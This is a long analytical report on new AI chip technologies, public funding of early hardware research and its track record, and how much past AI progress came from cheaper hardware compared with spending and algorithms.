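The six chips ran all hundred layers of the calculation at once and needed 62 times fewer clock cycles than running the layers in sequence would have taken. This figure compares two ways of using CN101, so it doesn't show how CN101 compares with a GPU. The chips didn't necessarily use 62 times less energy either, because more of the hardware is busy in each cycle. Coles gives no energy measurement, and Quanta Magazine noted that outside experts had not yet assessed the device.

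Larger claims for such chips need even more care. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) projects that a p-bit chip called Z1 would use 390,000 times less energy than an H100 for one step of a design problem, and acknowledges that this isn't a measurement. The projection includes the energy for updating p-bits but not for reading out the answer or keeping the chip switched on, even though readout takes most of the time. Z1 would also be about 15 times slower, taking 7.5 milliseconds per step against the H100's 0.49. If the rest of the system drew one watt during those 7.5 milliseconds, the energy advantage would shrink to about 26-fold. The problem was also too small to use the H100's full capacity.

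Simulations by a US national laboratory are promising but preliminary. The Molecular Foundry (2026) reports that a simulated thermodynamic network correctly classified 93% of handwritten digits. Stephen Whitelam, a researcher there, told Quanta Magazine that current designs are about as capable as the small neural networks of around 1990.

### What better arithmetic does for the whole machine

As with cost, improving only the arithmetic may barely change a computer's total energy use. Suppose that arithmetic takes 40% of the energy and moving data takes 60%. If a new device makes the arithmetic 100 times more efficient, the overall gain is

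1 / (0.6 + 0.4/100) = 1.66

Even free arithmetic would raise the gain only to 1.67.

The 40% share is only an illustration. For the 70-billion-weight model, the share calculated from the energy figures given earlier varies widely with how many users each fetch serves.

| Users sharing each fetch | Arithmetic's share of the energy | Gain from 100-fold better arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5% | 1.05 |
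| 20 | about 48% | 1.9 |
| 200 | about 90% | 9.5 |

These shares are based on published figures for energy use per operation, not on measurements of a running machine. The last row is too favorable because it leaves out each user's key-value cache.

In-memory computing can do better because it also avoids moving the weights. If arithmetic takes 40% of the energy, moving weights 45% and moving everything else 15%, cutting the first two 100-fold would make the whole machine about 6.3 times more efficient. Bramhavar's original thesis for ARIA similarly sought technologies that improved both the calculation and the data transfer, or worked on a large enough scale to spread the overhead of the transfer over many operations.

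### Which devices suit which jobs

Edge devices are the easiest place to start. They typically run small models whose weights rarely change, and many can tolerate slightly less accurate answers for longer battery life. Flash, phase-change and resistive memories suit these conditions, and ferroelectric memories might too. Photonic chips could suit tasks that need an answer extremely quickly. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues used a photonic device for the first layer of an image classifier and an IBM phase-change chip for deeper layers, and lost about one percentage point of accuracy.

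Edge chips can also improve without new physics. Sun, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-hardware co-design of neuromorphic networks with dual memory pathways*, designed a digital chip together with the brain-inspired network it runs. In detailed circuit simulations, the chip was over five times as energy-efficient as comparable designs. A device based on new physics would have to beat chips like this as well as today's products.

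Stacked flash currently looks like the strongest candidate for large-scale inference. A trained model's weights stay fixed, so they could remain in the flash while conventional memory holds the key-value cache, which changes with every token. The largest obstacle is scale, since the test chip's model had 11 million weights and a large language model has thousands of times more. Engineers would also have to show that errors stay small across many more layers.

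Thermodynamic chips are more speculative, but they may suit image and video generation, which needs randomness anyway. Coles argues that p-bits have a further disadvantage because users must train new models for them. Normal now concentrates on language models and plans to combine its approach with in-memory computing. Coles says Normal's current reference systems run models with up to 128 billion parameters, but doesn't give their speed or energy use.

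Frontier training is much harder for all of these devices. Training changes the weights at every step, and a long run has many steps. To change weights in the stacked flash, the chip has to erase a whole block and then carefully reset the cells one by one, and repeated erasing wears the flash out. An effective precision of three or four bits is also much lower than developers normally use for training. Photonic modulators can change weights quickly and without that kind of wear, but loss, size and precision are still problems. Fast matrix inversion could help with some advanced training methods, but most of the work in training today's models is ordinary matrix multiplication.

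Optical links can help frontier training more directly than devices that calculate in new ways. Thousands of chips have to exchange data throughout a training run, and better links can speed up that exchange without changing how the chips calculate.

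## How often does early public research end up in working computers?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often early public research leads to working computers. Research agencies call success "transition", meaning that a research result passes into a larger programme, a product or government use. In 2015, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could not work out how often DARPA's research did this, because the agency defined and assessed transition inconsistently. Individual histories suggest that even a successful idea can take more than a decade to reach the market, and that private companies pay for most of its development. Studies of small public grants are more encouraging, but they mostly count investment and patents rather than working computers.

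### After the device works

A laboratory needs one good device, while a factory has to make thousands that behave alike. Some chips on every wafer fail because of dust or flaws in the silicon. A common approximation for the share that work is

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For a chip of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that factories print, a defect density of 0.1 gives a yield of 45%. If an unfamiliar material raised the density to 0.5, the yield would fall to 2%. Designers can add spare circuits to rescue some chips. In analogue devices, even a memory cell without defects can have the wrong conductance.

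Design mistakes also waste time and money. Dharmendra Modha, the engineer who led IBM's work on brain-inspired chips, writes in *False Positives and False Negatives* (2026) that wrongly committing a design to manufacture loses "a year and the budget", and a year is the full length of a seedling.

The finished chip needs a package that supplies power, removes heat and carries signals. For a photonic chip, the package also has to line up lasers or optical fibres with tiny structures on the chip's surface. The chip also needs memory and a network fast enough to keep it supplied with data, and software that lets programmers run their existing models without rewriting them. Finally, a customer has to buy it, which often means trusting a small company to deliver spare parts and software updates for years.

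A working device still needs manufacture, packaging, memory and networking, software, and a customer. If each of these had an independent 70% chance of going well, about 17% of working devices would get through all five. The 70% is invented, but the calculation shows how an idea can fail even when no single step looks especially hard.

### Testing new parts in a full rack

Start-ups have trouble proving themselves at this stage because the dominant suppliers sell large, closed systems with no obvious place for another company's parts. ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab is meant to provide open systems. ARIA says it is providing £50 million for the lab and the British government £20 million. CommonAI, a community interest company (a British business with a social purpose), runs the lab.

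The lab builds racks (cabinets of connected computers) that each contain only one unproven technology, which makes it easier to find out why a system does well or badly. Outside users run AI models on each rack so that the lab can compare the whole system with commercial ones.

ARIA plans a new rack every six months. If commercial chips improve by 40% a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, they would improve by about 18% between racks, so the lab should be able to compare each new part with hardware close to the best on sale.

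The first three racks, which ARIA calls clusters, don't involve a new way of calculating:

- Cluster 1, with Quettaflop AI, tests whether cheap or older GPUs can run models usefully if each handles some of the layers and passes its results to the next.
- Cluster 2, with Callosum, combines different kinds of AI chip and gives each the work that suits it.
- Cluster 3, with Oriole Networks, uses light to switch connections between chips.

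ARIA later added a fourth cluster to test a processor from the company Lumai, which calculates with light. On its page, ARIA advertises 90% lower power consumption in data centres and 50 times the processing speed. Testing the processor in a full rack is a good way to check these figures.

The lab works at a later stage than a seedling project, testing whether a device that already works improves a complete machine. Partners have to match ARIA's contribution with money or technical work, which would be difficult for a university group with only a laboratory device. The lab tests only inference, not training.

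### Public money for later stages

The British government went further in June 2026 with a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan. In *A decisive shift to power British AI*, it set aside £150 million for an advance market commitment to buy inference chips that outperform the current state of the art. Under such a commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't yet exist commercially, provided that it meets an agreed specification. A further £250 million is for buying more specialised chips as they mature. The chips are for the country's public AI computers, including a £750 million supercomputer due in 2030.

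A seedling pays a team to try something, whether or not it works, while an advance market commitment pays only for a product that meets the specification, so the companies and their investors bear the cost of failure. The commitment can reassure those investors that a customer exists, but it does little for a laboratory that can't afford to develop a product first. The plan also has a separate £120 million programme to help firms design and test new chips, and that sum includes the government's money for the Scaling Inference Lab.

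A fixed specification can go out of date before the new hardware arrives, as ARIA's original cost target did. Some likely bidders also have larger sources of money than the plan. Fractile, which ARIA funded through Scaling Compute, and Olix, another British chip start-up, had together raised more than $440 million.

The United States has more money for this stage but has spent very little of it. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for microelectronics research, separately from its factory subsidies. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) found that the Department of Commerce had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion and spent about 5% of the $11 billion, mostly on the government's own research and administration. Apart from $64.1 million in costs on a cancelled award, only $16.1 million had reached award winners, which is roughly MicroE4AI's maximum funding.

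The largest cancellation, $7.4 billion, ended the work of Natcast, a non-profit that was setting up a national semiconductor centre. The centre was to include a prototyping facility to help companies move from laboratory research to full-scale production. Commerce said that the previous administration's creation of Natcast had broken federal law. GAO estimated that the change of approach meant the loss of at least two years of planning, and Commerce has yet to explain in detail how it will replace the centre.

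Commerce has since made new awards. Three of them, totaling $900 million, fund a light source for chip factories, AI methods for finding new materials, and silicon-carbide chips for harsh environments. None of the three pays directly for a new AI processor.

In July 2026, the Department of Commerce offered seven companies a total of $874 million through letters of intent, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. The offers included up to $300 million to GlobalFoundries for optical links beside AI processors and up to $245 million to Kepler for AI memory that uses ferroelectric materials. Extropic could get up to $75 million for thermodynamic chips, about 60 times the average MicroE4AI project. Commerce still had to examine and approve each offer. It has been finalising other offers, and in November 2026 it signed an award of up to $38 million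 with Diraq, a quantum-computing company, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, welcomes the shift in public funding from factories towards packaging, memory and optics, where modest sums might attract private investors. Unlike a seedling, a CHIPS award can pay for commercial development, and the government takes shares in the company. This gives taxpayers part of any profit, but it may also make officials favour companies that look like good investments. Those companies are the most able to raise money elsewhere.

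| Scheme | What the public money buys | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Seedling | Evidence on whether a risky idea deserves more research | Usually under $1 million each |
| Scaling Inference Lab | Tests of new parts in complete machines | £70 million for the lab |
| UK advance market commitment | Chips that meet an agreed specification | £150 million |
| CHIPS research awards | Development towards a product, and shares in the company | $30–300 million each in the July 2026 letters |

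### The FinFET

The clearest success for early public research on chips is probably the FinFET, a transistor in which current flows through a thin upright fin. In a flat transistor, an electrode called the gate controls the current from above. As the transistor shrinks, the gate controls the current less well, and some leaks through even when the transistor is off. In a FinFET, the gate controls the current from the sides of the fin. Chenming Hu of the University of California, Berkeley, compared this to stopping a bleeding vein by pinching it from both sides.

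In 1997 DARPA asked researchers for ways to build transistors smaller than 25 nanometres. *The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005* (O'Reagan and Fleming, 2018) explains that this was ambitious because the best transistors of the time measured about 250 nanometres, and the industry expected to reach only 35 nanometres by 2014. DARPA's programme manager, Fabian Pease, also wanted to find out whether researchers thought the ordinary transistor would soon need an exotic replacement. He received ten to twelve proposals, all for smaller versions of the ordinary transistor, which suggested, before he had funded any of them, that researchers did not think so.

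After Hu's colleague Jeffrey Bokor heard about the programme, Hu sketched two designs and the team won a four-year grant. By 2000 the team had built working devices, according to IEEE (2020), the engineers' professional association.

DARPA's grant paid for evidence that the transistor worked and that manufacturers could make it, but not for the original idea. Digh Hisamoto, a researcher at the Japanese company Hitachi, had published a similar design by 1990, and he joined the Berkeley team while on leave. Hu told IEEE that others who read the early papers thought such a transistor would be hard to build and might not work.

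Companies then took over much of the cost. *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (Rhodes, 2011) lists Intel, IBM, AMD and three others as funders of the later Berkeley research, alongside DARPA. Intel also did its own work during the 2000s and announced its version of the transistor in May 2011, with mass production due by the end of the year. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan dates the first products to 2012.

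The idea therefore took about 14 years to get from DARPA's call to Intel's factories, including 11 years after the first working devices. Counting from 1995, DARPA's date for the programme, it took 16 years. The delay was largely due to manufacturers still being able to shrink flat transistors, rather than to the technical work. Hu explained that "you never fix anything that's not broken". Even in 2011, some of Intel's competitors called its decision to switch a potentially disastrous gamble.

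At 40% a year, commercial chips would improve about 110-fold in 14 years, enough to erase almost any rival's lead. The FinFET avoided this problem because it was used in commercial chips rather than competing with them. Manufacturers could keep much of their equipment and knowledge, and programmers didn't have to change anything. O'Reagan and Fleming conclude that the design succeeded largely because it was not too radical. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have used FinFETs since 2016, so in this case DARPA's money contributed to the machines that train large AI models.

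It is harder to say how much the grant contributed. Mark Bohr, a senior researcher at Intel, credited the Berkeley work, earlier publications and Intel's own research with helping to build confidence in the design. IBM, AT&T and Stanford had also applied to DARPA's programme, and Hitachi already had a similar transistor. Somebody would probably have built a FinFET without the grant, perhaps a few years later.

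### IBM's brain-inspired chips

IBM's brain-inspired chips had much longer public support but less commercial success. Work on them began in 2008 under SyNAPSE, a DARPA programme to build a low-power chip modelled on the brain. In August 2014 IBM presented TrueNorth, which had 5.4 billion transistors arranged as a million artificial neurons. Like nerve cells, these neurons sent signals only when there was something to send.

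IBM's TrueNorth chip used less than a tenth of a watt. On pattern-recognition tests it needed about a hundredth of the energy of the best conventional systems, according to DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014). Scientific American's *Brain Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* reported that DARPA had by then spent about $53 million on IBM's part of the programme. But AI developers were settling on a different kind of neural network, which exchanges ordinary numbers and runs well on GPUs.

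IBM's next chip, NorthPole, ran those ordinary networks instead of using the nerve-like signals. It still placed memory beside the circuits that calculate, so data travel only a short distance. The project nearly ended before the chip was built. In DefenseScoop's *What IBM’s new AI-enabling, brain-inspired computer chips could mean for DOD* (2023), the Pentagon official Maynard Holliday recalled that the previous administration had cancelled the funding. His office restored it after IBM's supporters approached him in 2021.

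IBM published results for NorthPole in October 2023. On a standard image-recognition test, the chip processed 25 times as many images per joule as common GPUs made with a similar process. IBM also reported that NorthPole beat the most advanced chips on the market. Holliday said the chip still had to cross a "valley of death" between prototype and volume production, and he hoped IBM would seek CHIPS Act money to do so.

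Two years later, *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) described a rack with 288 NorthPole cards. Besides the NorthPole chip, the IBM team had to build a circuit board with a second, programmable chip to move data, a driver, software to run models across many servers, and a training method that let models work with 4-bit numbers. The rack used 30 kilowatts, needed no liquid cooling, and produced a new token for each user every 2.8 milliseconds when running a model with 8 billion weights.

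NorthPole's memory is extremely fast, but each chip holds only 224 megabytes, which limits what it can run. The whole rack holds about 65 gigabytes, less than the 80 gigabytes attached to one Nvidia H100. A model with 120 billion weights would need 440 cards in two racks. DeBole and colleagues see a market in smaller models for businesses but still call the system a research prototype.

Public funding for NorthPole continues. ExecutiveBiz's *IBM Secures Air Force Contract for NorthPole Chip Software & Hardware* reports that, in the chip's latest contract, the US Air Force agreed to pay $48.2 million for work that runs until May 2027. Modha says American defence agencies have provided more than $225 million since 2008. In August 2026 he announced that he was running a start-up but did not disclose what it does.

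After 18 years, the effort has produced respected chips and several further contracts, but no chip in volume production. An agency could count the Pentagon's rescue of NorthPole or the Air Force contract as a transition, since each carried the research into a larger government effort. Neither would count if a transition meant a computer that customers can buy, so any transition rate depends heavily on the definition used.

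### Lightmatter's change of product

Lightmatter reached the market faster, but with a different product than it started with. Its founder Nicholas Harris was building photonic chips for quantum computing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he noticed students crowding into lectures on deep learning. According to MIT News' *Startup accelerates progress toward light-speed computing*, he realised that the same chips could do the matrix multiplication in neural networks. He and two colleagues founded the company in 2017.

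In 2020 Lightmatter presented Envise, a processor that calculates with light. A year later it introduced Passage, which carries data between chips. TechInsights' *Lightmatter Connects Chiplets Optically* explains that the change grew out of the company's work on computing, when its engineers found that slow connections between processors stopped them from benefiting from faster processors. IARPA's seedling on photonic computing also began in 2021, so IARPA was funding computing with light just as Lightmatter was finding a better market for optical connections.

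Lightmatter has continued to research photonic computing, and in April 2025 it published results in *Nature* from a processor that recognised images, classified text and played Atari games. But in a note at the start of *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), the company describes this research as a look ahead and today's problem as "interconnecting millions of chips". Its timeline in *Building What Comes Next* puts a full photonic computing system in 2030 or later.

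The optical links are much closer to general use. Lightmatter (2026) presented them in October in a network switch and a server for AI chips, built with the manufacturer Flex and other partners. The company plans to start producing one version in 2026 and a more tightly integrated one in 2027, about ten years after its founding, but hardware schedules often slip.

Like the FinFET, Passage improves machines that customers already want, while Envise has to compete with those machines. Lightmatter also shows why it is hard to trace a product back to a particular grant. Engineers who learned to control light on silicon for one purpose used that knowledge for another, and a list of project results would probably leave out the connection.

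### What studies of public grants have found

Histories like these can't show what would have happened without public money. Economists have come closer by comparing applicants that narrowly won a grant with others that narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in other ways, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grant.

Howell (2017) used this method in *Financing Innovation* to study US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how far down the list the money went. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from roughly 10% to 19%. It also increased patents and revenue. The effect was larger for firms that had trouble raising money. Howell's evidence suggests that the grants helped by paying for prototypes that investors could evaluate.

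An increase of nine percentage points is about one additional venture-backed firm for every eleven grants, or around $1.7 million for each additional firm. That is good value if the firm succeeds, although many venture-backed firms don't. A second grant of about $1 million did much less to attract investors, which supports the idea behind seedlings.

In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong studied how the choice of topic affects the results. The US Air Force had traditionally asked small firms for specific technologies, but it then added open competitions in which firms could propose anything that might be useful to it. The researchers again compared applicants near the cutoff. Winning an open competition raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by about five percentage points and made it more likely to patent and to win other defence contracts.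 Winning a traditional competition had no measurable effect on these outcomes.

The open awards were also smaller, typically $50,000 for three months, so award size doesn't explain their success. They attracted younger firms with less experience of government work, but the researchers concluded that this explained only part of the difference and that openness itself helped. DARPA's office-wide calls are more like the open competitions, while its quick scheme for narrow topics is closer to the traditional ones. The comparison with DARPA is loose, because most firms in the Air Force study had technology that was fairly close to a product.

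The evidence on the energy agency ARPA-E is less favourable. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger, Baker and Anadón, 2020) followed 25 start-ups that the agency had funded in 2010. The start-ups patented more than rejected applicants and more than other clean-technology firms. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than the other firms. The agency seems to have encouraged invention without getting its start-ups from invention to sales. With only 25 firms, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

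The 2015 GAO report is the most relevant to DARPA, but it gives no success rate because the agency's records on 150 programmes completed between 2010 and 2014 were too inconsistent to calculate one. GAO examined ten programmes in detail and found that transition depended most on demand from the armed forces or industry, and on a connection to a field in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Working closely with likely users and meeting clear technical goals also helped. The FinFET had all of these advantages. NorthPole has had lasting government interest, but commercial demand for it has been much weaker.

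Later studies found mixed results. *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants* (Santoleri, Mina, Di Minin and Martelli, 2024) found that European Union grants to small firms increased investment, patents and private funding. *Firm performance and state innovation funding* (Wang, Li and Furman, 2017) examined a large state programme in China and found no evidence that its grants improved survival, patenting or access to venture capital. Small grants can work, but the result depends on which firms get them and how officials choose those firms.

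### What this means for AI chips

None of these studies measured whether a new kind of computer reached customers. Venture capital and patents are early signs at best, because a photonics start-up can raise hundreds of millions of dollars and own many patents before it sells a processor.

Private money may also have been easier to find for AI chips than for clean energy. Howell found the largest effects among firms that struggled to raise funds. Lightmatter already had investors, so IARPA's award probably made less difference to it than it would have to a university group or a new company with an unfashionable idea. A public agency that wants to change what gets built should look for applicants that investors are likely to refuse, although investors sometimes refuse an idea because it is bad.

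Agencies publicise their successes. DARPA has good reason to talk about the FinFET, and much less reason to follow up on projects that ended without a notable result. We can infer little about the success rate from one success unless we know how many projects the agency funded. Even a full list of projects wouldn't show how many of the successes would have happened without the agency's funding.

Supporters of public research reply that counting products misses much of the benefit. At least eighteen students, postdoctoral researchers and industry visitors made significant contributions to the FinFET, and several of the students and postdocs went on to work for chip companies. Hu later spent three years as chief technology officer of TSMC. A failed project can train people just as well, and if its results are published, other laboratories can avoid repeating it.

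In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) used differences in how American states topped up federal energy grants to estimate that for every patent a grant winner produced, other organisations produced three more by building on the work. About 40% of this wider benefit went abroad. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that, on average, public research money attracts private money instead of replacing it. When government-funded research rose by 10%, largely because of defence spending, companies increased their own research by 5–6%.

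This is a strong argument for public research as a whole, but an agency can't use it to judge whether a particular set of chip seedlings was worthwhile. Benefits that spread widely are hard to trace, so a supporter can credit them to almost any project. Agencies could narrow the dispute by keeping the rankings of rejected applicants and checking on both funded and rejected applicants after five and ten years.

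They would need to do this across many programmes, because a single programme like MicroE4AI, which had twelve projects, is too small. By a standard statistical calculation, a study would need about 240 winners and 240 losers to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Howell found.

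## How much of past AI progress came from better hardware?

Cheaper computation accounts for about a quarter of the recent growth in the computing power that developers use to train the largest AI models, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Developers also get more out of each operation because algorithms and training data have improved. With those gains included, cheaper hardware's share of overall progress falls to roughly 7–17%. Researchers dispute how much each factor contributed, because the most valuable new algorithms seem to have helped mainly on large computers.

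### Spending, chips and algorithms

The usual accounting has two equations:

training compute = spending × price-performance

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is the gain from better methods since some reference date, and effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the operations, effective compute is ten times the physical amount. Estimates of the gain usually include the effect of better training data.

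Training compute is spending multiplied by chip performance per dollar, so its annual growth factor is the product of theirs. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4- to 6-fold). Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023 (interval 36–66%). Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the estimated 5, although the estimates cover different periods.

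Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to estimate. In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that it improves about 10-fold a year, and gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each term gets a share of the total:

share = ln(yearly growth of one term) / ln(yearly growth of the whole)

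The table uses 3.5-fold growth in spending, 1.49-fold growth in price-performance, and a range of assumptions about algorithms. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Spending | Price-performance | Algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| 2-fold | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| 3-fold | 46% | 15% | 40% |
| 10-fold | 32% | 10% | 58% |
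| 50-fold | 23% | 7% | 70% |

Price-performance contributes less than spending in every row. The first row, which covers training compute alone, is fairly robust, since using either end of Epoch AI's interval for chips moves the hardware share only from 24% to 20% or 29%.

In another breakdown of training compute, Epoch AI found that since 2018 the speed of the chips has grown 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips in a training run 1.69-fold, and the length of a run 1.53-fold. In logarithms, faster chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth, more chips for two-fifths and longer runs for a third. The hardware share is similar to that in the earlier breakdown partly by coincidence, because a chip that is twice as fast and costs twice as much raises speed without improving price-performance.

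### What counts as a cheaper chip

Epoch AI estimated price-performance by dividing the total peak speed of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. The ratio rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then began to double yearly as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. At that rate, cheaper hardware would explain only 17% of a 5-fold yearly rise in training compute.

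The 49% figure leaves out the gain from using lower-precision numbers. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits gets the same score. A developer who halved the precision once during those three years would have gained another 26% a year.

The figure also reflects profit margins. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of the GB300 includes Nvidia's profit. If competition forced Nvidia to accept a smaller profit, performance per dollar would improve without any change to the chip.

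### Where the chip gains came from

In a 2023 chip conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Nvidia said that the peak inference speed of its chips had risen 1,000-fold in ten years. It attributed a factor of 16 to numbers with fewer bits, 12.5 to more complex instructions and 2.5 to better manufacturing. A later version of the breakdown, available from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, puts the rise at 5,000-fold over 12 years, from about 4 trillion operations per second to 20,000 trillion.

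| Cause | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers with fewer bits | 32-fold | 41% |
| More complex instructions, mainly for matrices | 12.5-fold | 30% |
| Smaller transistors (28 to 4 nanometres) | 3-fold | 13% |
| Sparsity (skipping weights that are zero) | 2-fold | 8% |
| Larger chips | 2-fold | 8% |

Complex instructions spread the overhead of managing each instruction over more arithmetic. A matrix instruction performs many multiplications and additions, where a simple instruction performs one of each. Nvidia's V100, which had circuits for matrix instructions, reached a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, up from 21 trillion on the P100.

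The breakdown probably understates manufacturing's contribution, because smaller transistors also made room for the matrix circuits. It also overstates the gain for training, which normally needs more precision than inference. According to Epoch AI, halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers gets about half of the 5,000-fold gain.

The FinFET transistor, which DARPA helped fund in the 1990s, contributed to the 3-fold gain from smaller transistors. FinFET is the clearest success of early public research on chips, but it contributed directly to only one of the smaller gains. The larger gains might have been impossible without FinFET.

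The breakdown covers only peak arithmetic, not memory or networking. Ma and Patterson found that memory bandwidth grew much more slowly than arithmetic for most of this period. Many programs therefore sped up by far less than Nvidia's chart suggests. That may have started to change. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a new index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

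The spending term also includes gains from better networks. A developer gains little from buying 100,000 chips if the chips sit idle most of the time, waiting for data from one another. When faster links make a larger cluster worthwhile, the accounting shows only the increase in spending.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much

Most researchers who estimate algorithmic progress collect published models and compare their abilities, training compute and release dates. Ho explains that they then either pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it has fallen, or fit a statistical model to the whole collection. Both methods have little data because developers often keep training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

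The first method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the compute needed to reach the same performance would fall by a factor of 244 million.

Even the more sensible estimates differ widely:

- Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance fell about 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval that Epoch AI now puts at 1.5 to 64.
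- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated 5-fold for one family of models, LLaMA, and 4-fold for its successor, LLaMA 2, with intervals of 2–10 and 1–10.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after the main training run.

Ho concedes that his 2024 estimate has a serious flaw. It assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

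The prices customers pay provide a separate check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year because of better hardware, better algorithms and competition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay that quotes the study, attributes about 3-fold of this to algorithms among open models. That would leave a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 for cheaper hardware and lower profits. But these are prices for running models, so the 3-fold figure may match the estimate for training only by coincidence.

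Some of the gain may have come from data. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 are nearly six years apart. At 10-fold a year, that amounts to about a million-fold progress, yet Ho notes that the two designs are fairly similar. In September 2026, Patel and Han compared the gains from better model designs with those from better data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. Under what they call a naive interpretation of their result, data engineering produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

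Crediting progress to data instead of algorithms doesn't change the hardware share in the table, because data and algorithms belong to the same term. But some of the better data comes from other AI models, which also took compute to train. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so part of what looks like better software comes from earlier spending on hardware.

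### Algorithms that needed large computers

The most serious challenge to the accounting comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, who tested old and new methods directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), they tried to find which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Researchers took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements increased it by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlapped. Earlier studies suggest that mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens might add another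 factor of about ten, which would still leave a gap of at least 290-fold.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights. They trained modern Transformers, the type of network behind most of today's language models, and Transformers that lacked most improvements made since 2017. They also trained LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time.

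The older Transformers stayed a roughly constant distance behind the modern ones, but the LSTMs fell further behind as the models improved. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the computation typical of notable models in 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

At 2023 scale, about 10²² operations, the researchers estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers contributed a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain, and both become more valuable as the amount of computation grows.

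For a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the same period. The researchers note that this is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years. So hardware may have improved faster than algorithms for a university laboratory with a few chips, while algorithms improved faster for the largest companies.

The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and increases the compute 4.1-fold each time, which is the historical rate. Its algorithm appears to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, because it is always twice as efficient as the ordinary Transformer.

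In this example, effective compute relative to an LSTM grows about 6.7-fold a year (4.1 × 1.63). The standard accounting credits about a quarter of that growth, in logarithms, to algorithms, even though the example involves no new inventions. In the extreme case where growth in compute gets that credit instead, hardware's share of growth in effective compute equals its share of growth in training compute, or about 24% on Epoch AI's figures. Larger computers would have achieved much less without the Transformer, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit between them.

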